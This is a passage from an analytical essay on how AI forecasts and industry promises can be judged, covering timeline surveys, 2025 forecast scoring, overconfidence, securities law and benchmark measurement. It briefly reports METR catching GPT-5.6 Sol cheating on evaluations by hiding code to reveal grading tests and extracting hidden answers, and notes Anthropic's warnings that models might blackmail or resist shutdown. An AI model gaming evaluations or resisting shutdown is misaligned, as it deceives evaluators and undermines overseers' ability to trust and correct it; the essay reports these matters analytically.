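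Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, so respondents who took it as the minimum might have raised all their expectations. The institute asked which scenario would fit best, so respondents who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose it. But their answers would look the same as those of respondents who expected the robots.

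### Dates that moved in both directions

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the latest results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If the forecast had stayed at 2061, the wait would have fallen only to 37 years.

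Three revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier respondents had not allowed enough for progress. Musk's repeated postponements counted against him for the same reason, but AI Impacts surveyed different people each time. Only about 10 percent of the researchers it invited in 2024 replied, and those at the leading companies were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. The forecasts also still depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be automated, instead of every task, the median answer was 2098, down from 2116 a year earlier.

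Over a longer period, expectations have changed less than these surveys suggest. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. The latest AI Impacts date falls within that range, though the two surveys used different samples and definitions.

The median date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus has moved later. In July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for this milestone and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Such a date can move later even while AI improves quickly, because a system has to meet all of the question's conditions. The 2028 date isn't directly comparable with the expert panel's 2050 date, because the panel was considering a much more demanding form of AGI.

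### The forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest (2025) collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most had some experience in AI. They were not a cautious group, since half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table gives the main results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
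|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
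| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right on average, but the nearly perfect one for FrontierMath benefited from the survey's timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. People who answered later knew about o3, and their higher forecasts raised the overall median.

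The forecasters' largest proportional error in the table was on public concern, which they put at more than three times its actual level. They also expected only about half of the companies' actual revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

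Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion. She thought she had made the opposite mistake in earlier years.

Mathematics then outran her expectations again. For the end of 2026 she predicted about 80 percent on FrontierMath's first three tiers of difficulty. Epoch had added a harder fourth tier in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

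### Scoring the sceptics

The superforecasters' dated, sceptical forecast of 2.3 percent for the Olympiad was badly wrong. Other sceptical claims have held, including Marcus's for 2025. Cotra, who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, gave only a 10 percent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, and a 5 percent chance that a system could outdo the world's leading expert in every field by then. With about five weeks left, nobody has shown that either has happened.

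Predictions that something won't happen soon are usually easy to get right. Someone who had predicted every year since 1957 that human-level AI would not arrive in the following year would have been correct nearly seventy times. That record would be just as good in the last year before human-level AI arrived, so it is weak evidence of when that will happen.

A sceptic can show more judgement by giving a probability, as Bouchard did when he put the chance of AI gaining the abilities in the panel's "slow" scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1 percent. Some of those abilities look close. The scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and METR's best measurement of the task length AI can handle at a 50 percent success rate is already at least twice that. The scenario's robots may take longer, since Metaculus's median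 forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032 when he wrote. Bouchard could therefore be right even if only one part of the scenario fails. But if someone gives a 0.1 percent chance to each of a thousand events, only about one should happen, and Bouchard has given no record of past forecasts that would justify such confidence.

Some sceptics avoid being wrong by deciding, once a machine passes a test, that the test never required intelligence. This habit is known as the "AI effect". Simon and Newell had treated a computer chess champion as a landmark in machine thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

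People who play chess very well can also do many other things, so before 1997 it was natural to expect the same of a machine. Deep Blue showed that this wasn't true of computers, so it was reasonable to think less of chess as a test of general intelligence. But a sceptic who had said that no computer could win without general intelligence should count the match as a failed prediction before choosing a new test. If sceptics keep changing the test without reporting failures, nobody can judge how accurate they have been.

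Enthusiasts can lower the standard. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a broad range of intellectual tasks. Although everyone was given that definition, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed and 3.9 percent thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample was small, but it shows how differently people can interpret a phrase like "broad range". The expert panel's definition is more precise. It compares AI with what professionals could do in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people improve. But the panel will vote on whether AI has met it, and its members could still disagree about what counts as a useful task.

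### Do these surprises support the larger promises?

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) defended people who took AI seriously before most institutions did. The Olympiad and FrontierMath results support him on the pace of technical progress. They also support promises about jobs, growth or superintelligence only if people who doubted those promises had expected different test results.

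The tournament's experts gave the Olympiad result an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent, so the result was about 3.7 times as likely on the experts' view. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now, on this result alone, put the chance that the experts have it at about 79 percent.

The accuracy of forecasts in the survey for 2025 gives no reason to prefer early dates for human-level AI, because participants who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland remarked that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI was on track for 2030, the participants' median date. But forecasters with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, so by the same argument AI was on track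 for their dates too. Some of them expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores measure what matters.

Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, since customers pay for it. Even unusually optimistic forecasters underestimated revenue, which is evidence against the view that nobody needs AI products. Revenue supports promises about jobs less directly, because a company may buy an AI tool to replace a programmer or to help one do more, and the seller's revenue can be the same in both cases. Economic growth depends on what buyers produce with the tool, which the seller's revenue doesn't measure.

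Superintelligence is even further from anything these forecasts tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, missing one of 43 problems, which it later solved. Mathematicians had written all 43 and knew the answers, so even a perfect score could show only that the model had matched them on those problems.

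## Why might informed people promise more than they deliver?

The people who build AI know more about it than almost anyone, yet most of the promises that made them famous were not met on time. Perhaps we hear mainly from the boldest of them, perhaps they honestly misjudge, or perhaps they exaggerate because they benefit from it. Each of these could produce the same missed dates, so we can't identify the cause from the missed dates alone.

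### Selection

Suppose a thousand forecasters estimate when AI will reach some milestone. Their errors follow a bell curve centred on the true date, with a standard deviation of five years, so the group as a whole is unbiased. Journalists quote only the 50 who give the earliest dates. All of those 50 will be at least about 8.2 years too early, and their average error will be

5 × φ(1.645) / 0.05 ≈ 10.3 years

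where φ(1.645), about 0.103, is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off the lowest 5 percent. Readers who see only these 50 will think that forecasters expect AI a decade too soon, although the group has no such tendency.

The next forecasts from the same 50 people would show why they were bold. If the cause was luck alone, their next errors would average zero. If lasting habits of mind and luck each account for half the variance in errors, they would be too early again, by about five years. Luck is a poor explanation of Musk's record, because he has repeatedly given dates that were too early and then postponed them.

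Some evidence suggests that the people who make the boldest predictions are unrepresentative. AI Digest's respondents were roughly right on average about benchmark scores in 2025, while most of the notable predictions that Taylor graded were too optimistic. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored thousands of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that the experts most in demand were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Journalists may seek out overconfident people, or attention may make people overconfident.

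Editors could correct for this by printing a speaker's record next to the new claim, but Marcus complains that they seldom do. When the Financial Times reported large promises by Suleyman, Marcus wanted it to mention his conflicts of interest and past predictions and to ask independent experts. One of Marcus's readers remarked that nobody got attention by predicting that things would stay roughly the same. Thais thinks researchers share the blame, because journalists often lack the training to check a technical claim and repeat the language they hear. For example, the paper on AlphaZero, a game-playing system, called it "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", though people who understood the games had designed it.

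Selection also affects who works on AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away is unlikely to found a company to build it. In Armstrong's data, AGI researchers were more optimistic than other AI researchers. They may have joined the field because they already expected AGI soon, or they may have come to expect it after working with colleagues who did. Asking people for their forecasts before they join and again a few years later would help separate these two explanations.

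### Sincere error

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the "planning fallacy", people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman saw this in a textbook-writing team he belonged to, whose members expected to finish in about two years. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

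In a study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), psychology students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took more than 55 days. In these studies, people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. If AI leaders make the same mistake, they should be more wrong about their own companies' timelines than about their rivals'. The planning fallacy could therefore explain why a company's product is late, but it is a weaker explanation for an overoptimistic forecast about the whole field.

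Founders in general are also confident that they will succeed. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 new business owners about their prospects, and 81 percent put their own odds of success at seven in ten or better. A third put them at ten in ten. Only 39 percent thought a business like theirs had odds of at least seven in ten. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones. But the survey reached only people who had already started a business, and most people who gave themselves a three-in-ten chance had presumably decided not to start one.

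People risk nothing when they answer a survey, so Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked at what chief executives did with their own money. Because an executive's salary and reputation already depend on one company, he should usually cash in his share options once they become very valuable and spread his risk. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) classed executives who kept holding such options as overconfident. Their odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher than other executives', and shareholders liked their deals less. When they announced one, their company's share price fell by 0.9 percent on average, against 0.12 percent for the others.

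Share sales also offer a test of sincerity, because an executive who knew his promises were empty would want to sell. At Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares were worth about $2 billion, or about 0.13 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. The test depends, however, on how much of their own holdings the founders sold and whether they keep selling.

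Overconfidence may have benefits. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2011) applied the options measure to large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and the link was stronger in competitive industries. This is perhaps partly because such executives attempt difficult inventions that a better-calibrated person would decline. But boards that want a change of direction may also choose confident leaders, so the study doesn't prove that the confidence caused the patents. If it did, a country could benefit from having overconfident people run its AI companies, but it would still be unwise to base its plans on the dates they predict.

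### Strategy

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, distinguishes optimism, in which forecasters believe their own mistaken figures, from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly distort figures to win approval. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), which he wrote with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, examined 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than promised, the average overrun was 28 percent, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. The three argued that honest forecasters would have learned from so many mistakes, so the promoters were probably lying.

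Experienced people still commit the planning fallacy, as Kahneman's team found. Selection can also lead to overpromising. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*, showed that a government that picks the projects with the best estimated returns will pick too many whose costs happened to be underestimated. The chosen projects then run over budget on average, even if every estimate was honest. Similarly, investors who back whichever AI company forecasts the fastest progress should expect progress to be slower than forecast, on average.

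AI companies have a motive to exaggerate, because promises help them raise money. Anthropic raised about $107 billion in November 2026, counting private sales of shares to firms such as Google and Nvidia. Promises also help with hiring, because a company that seems about to build superintelligence can offer researchers a place in history and shares that may rise sharply in value. Thais describes how investors' hopes of quick returns push developers to exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work and play down safety concerns, a problem the anthropologist Steve Rayner called the "novelty trap".

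Exaggeration can persist even when it fools nobody. If investors have learned to halve every founder's claims, a founder who states hers honestly will look half as good as she is. She has to double her claims to be understood correctly. An outsider who took them literally would call her a liar, even though her investors have an accurate picture.

Wanting money and staff doesn't prove that someone is knowingly overpromising, because a sincere believer in superintelligence would want them too. Better evidence would be a private email or internal budget that contradicted the public promise, or a forecast that moved earlier whenever the company needed funds. It would also help to know whether the same people speak differently when a false statement could bring serious penalties, as it can under American securities law.

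### What US law permits

Investors can sue over false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, but courts dismiss suits over vague enthusiasm, which lawyers call puffery. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei called the arrival of machine intelligence "one of the seminal moments in human history", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic had used the same phrase in October in inviting people to invest. A court would probably treat the remark as puffery, because no event could prove it false.

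Specific forecasts are riskier, and Congress partly protected them in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under its "safe harbour", an investor's lawsuit over a listed company's forecast generally fails if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also fails if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can still bring a case.

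Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbour. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has little record for investors to check, and it is liable for material falsehoods in its registration statement even if they were unintentional. Courts may still excuse an optimistic forecast that came with specific warnings, which is one reason companies write long warnings. After the IPO, the safe harbour generally covers new forecasts. Companies therefore have to be most careful while preparing to list, and it is always legally safer for them to make vague promises than exact ones.

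The SEC has punished "AI washing", or false claims about using AI, but its best-known cases concern claims about current use rather than predictions. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misdescribed their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand. To prove such a case, the SEC only has to compare the claim with the product. To punish a promise of superintelligence by 2028, it would have to show that the speaker didn't believe the promise or had hidden facts that undermined it.

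### What companies tell investors

Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that building AI data centres in space was "a no-brainer", and that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. In February he called space-based AI "obviously the only way to scale". By April SpaceX was warning potential investors that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable (Reuters, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026).

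SpaceX gave more detail in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June. Nobody had ever operated AI computing in orbit or tried to, and engineers could not easily repair or upgrade equipment there. SpaceX would need a fully reusable version of its Starship rocket for large numbers of AI satellites to make economic sense. Cheaper energy on Earth could remove much of the advantage of computing in orbit, and slower growth in demand for AI could mean that ordinary data centres are enough.

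Much of the contrast between SpaceX's listed risks and Musk's speeches proves little, because securities law requires companies to list their risks. Reuters points out that the list also protects them from later lawsuits. The list gives no probabilities, so "may not achieve commercial viability" could mean a 5 percent chance of failure or a 95 percent chance. But SpaceX also conceded that the timeline for orbital AI and its other ambitious projects "may be difficult or impossible to determine". If so, Musk had little basis for saying two to three years.

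SpaceX was not consistently cautious. It estimated the potential market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent of the total for all its businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). That figure is what all possible customers might spend, however few of them may choose SpaceX. The company warned in the same document that such estimates might be wrong. In 2025 its AI business, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion.

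Anthropic's leaders had been making frightening public statements about AI for years, so journalists wondered how its lawyers would describe the risks in its IPO prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) even tried drafting the warning. The prospectus appeared on 26 October, and nearly a third of its 335 pages dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own staff shared this concern. It also warned that models might blackmail people or resist being shut down, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

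*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. But the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

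thezvi also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. CBS News reported Anthropic's warnings about the same process. A model could pass hidden flaws to its successors, and new models might arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that its abilities could outpace its safety.

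Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic said little about the risks to people other than investors, and he proposed a second prospectus for the public. The law requires a prospectus to disclose what could hurt the shares, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding anything.

OpenAI has delayed its IPO, so investors have no prospectus to compare with Altman's promises. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

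The two published prospectuses are weak evidence of deliberate exaggeration. Musk's promise became much more cautious when SpaceX faced liability for it. We would expect that if he had been exaggerating on purpose, but also if he believed the promise and his lawyers did not.

### Are warnings of extinction marketing?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to describe criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and turns the promised benefits into dangers. His main targets were academics and journalists, but people now make a similar charge against the companies themselves.

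The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. Serazio (2026) replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. He argued that investors are paying for the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end human history.

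Serazio's own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Other companies have advertised AI that organises a book club or helps with a eulogy. They evidently don't think that talking about the end of the world in their advertisements would persuade customers.

thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The same is true of every other investment, so the risk of extinction gives a purely selfish investor no reason to put her money elsewhere, and the company loses very little by warning her about it. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, three weeks after publishing its warnings. The warnings evidently did not frighten buyers away, though they may not have attracted any either.

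By thezvi's account, Anthropic played down extinction when it was selling shares, which suggests that the risk impresses investors less than Serazio supposes. Frightening the public can also cost AI companies money, because frightened voters may demand regulation. Ya Libnan reported that investors were already nervous before the IPO about a possible Democratic crackdown on AI. A company might still welcome rules that hurt its smaller rivals more, or hope that its warnings will make it look like the responsible choice. Anthropic did present itself in its prospectus as taking a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

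The warnings are also older than the companies. A Prospect essay that is very critical of them traces the theme to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots that wipe out humanity. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic. So nobody invented the idea to sell chatbots, though companies can still use it for that purpose.

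Some people who give these warnings have little to gain from AI sales. Hinton, who called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon quit his job at Anthropic about ten weeks before its IPO. Such people can still have other interests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sell a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and run an institute devoted to the problem, so they would lose status if the danger turned out to be imaginary, but that gives them no reason to make AI companies look valuable.

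Decisions that hurt a company's business are better evidence of sincerity than its words. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a planned release over safety concerns, though a company worried only about lawsuits might have done the same. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan recounts that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal shows that Anthropic was willing to lose business over a principle, but the principle wasn't about extinction. thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow AI development alone.

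In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation, so OpenAI's delayed IPO does not count as a sacrifice.

The Prospect essay is less concerned with motives than with whom we listen to. It suggests that industry leaders have come to believe their own myth, which would make them sincere. In the essay, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract governments from existing technology. That could happen even if every warning were honest. But concern about extinction could also make governments keener to regulate AI in general, and the essay offers no evidence about which effect is larger.

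In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She has a point about the numbers. Hubinger's work may teach him a great deal about how AI models behave, but nobody has practice at forecasting human extinction, so his 10 percent is an informed opinion. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but it doesn't make his estimate of the danger more accurate.

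## How can a claim be tested before its deadline?

We can't tell from someone's reasons for making a promise whether it will come true, and by the deadline the money may already be gone. But most promises about AI imply that other things will happen first, and people can check for those now. The following procedure has five steps.

1. Restate the claim with a resolution criterion.
2. List what should be visible earlier if the claim is true, and would probably be missing if it is false.
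3. Find a base rate, which is how often similar claims have come true.
4. Check who made the measurements, and what they had to decide to get a number.
5. Write down a probability, or make a bet.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a good claim to test early because the deadline is about sixteen months away and several outside groups have made relevant measurements.

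### Restating the claim

OpenAI says that the automated researcher would work under human supervision, but it doesn't say how much of the research it would do. A scale from Epoch AI helps make this more exact. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. OpenAI's description fits AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

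Sarma and colleagues advise planners who expect AGI to take a long time to revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. With a threshold like this, OpenAI's claim could read: "On 31 March 2028, AI systems do at least half of OpenAI's research at AL4 or above, and outside evaluators with access to its records agree." Each task should count in proportion to the hours a skilled person would need for it, because otherwise a thousand trivial tasks could outweigh one hard project. OpenAI never promised half, so it might reject this wording, but it would then have to say what share it means.

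If the claim is true, we should see signs of it well before 2028. AI should reliably complete longer tasks in independent tests. Programmers and researchers should finish real work faster with AI than without it, and produce more finished work, not just more code. People at OpenAI should have to step in less often during long tasks. Higher spending on AI tools would be weak evidence, because spending would probably rise whether or not the tools were close to replacing researchers.

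### One model, two scores

Test scores are the easiest of these signs to look up, but they depend on both the model and its harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and number of attempts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

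The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The model can carry forward notes it writes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which keep the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. The choice of harness made more difference than how much the model reasoned. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

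OpenAI had noticed the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to work out each game afresh after every move because it couldn't see its earlier plans. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

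The press also confused the two harnesses. When OpenAI launched Astra, it presented 99.9 percent as reaching the top of the benchmark. Many reports then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still about an eightfold improvement.

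The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and the Provider Adapter is better for finding out what a model can do in its maker's own products. OpenAI would run an automated researcher in its own software, so the Provider Adapter score of 99.9 percent is more relevant to its claim. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on, and neither score measures that.

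### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons are closer to the claim's subject because they concern software tasks that take people hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the 50 percent horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

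| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a stolen answer as a success overstates the model's ability, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

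The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every six months, the choice of scoring rule would change the estimate as much as two years of progress. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

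Completing a task half the time is also a low standard for a researcher. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. If it completes tasks of length h half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h)

The chance reaches 80 percent only when t is about a third of h, and 99 percent only when t is about one-seventieth of h. A system with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes.

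METR's results for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview differ even more, with at least 16 hours at 50 percent reliability and 3.1 hours at 80 percent. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in other ways, so the model fails at some short ones. How reliable a system has to be depends on how easily people can check its work. A system that fails half the time can still be very useful if a test reveals its mistakes within a minute, but probably not if they surface only after a month of experiments.

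### Do programmers know how much AI helps them?

Tests of a model working alone leave out the time people spend explaining tasks to it and correcting its work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this in a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, mature open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

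Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Experts who read a description of the trial were even further off. The 34 economists predicted an average saving of 39 percent, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

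The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they expected AI to save time when it actually slowed them down. Screen recordings suggest that some of the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them, though the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to its code.

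The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so its size is uncertain. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, with many unwritten conventions that were unavailable to AI. A programmer starting something new might have gained a lot from using it. The study also gives a reason to doubt surveys that ask people whether AI speeds up their work, since these programmers had used AI for many hours on their own work and still couldn't tell whether it had made them faster or slower.

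### Why the follow-up was harder to read

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) thinks that programmers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

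The main problem was a selection effect. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Among the participants, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

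Suppose AI cuts half of a programmer's tasks from 20 hours each to 2, and the other half take 2 hours with or without it. One task of each kind takes 4 hours with AI and 22 without, so AI cuts the total by 82 percent. If he submits only the second kind, the trial will show no effect from AI. METR believes that such selection affected only a minority of programmers and tasks, so the real bias was probably much smaller than in this example.

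Programmers who used several agents at once also found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR is now considering running shorter trials with higher pay or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent programmers from holding back work that suits AI best, but the results might be less representative of their ordinary work.

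### Code written and software used

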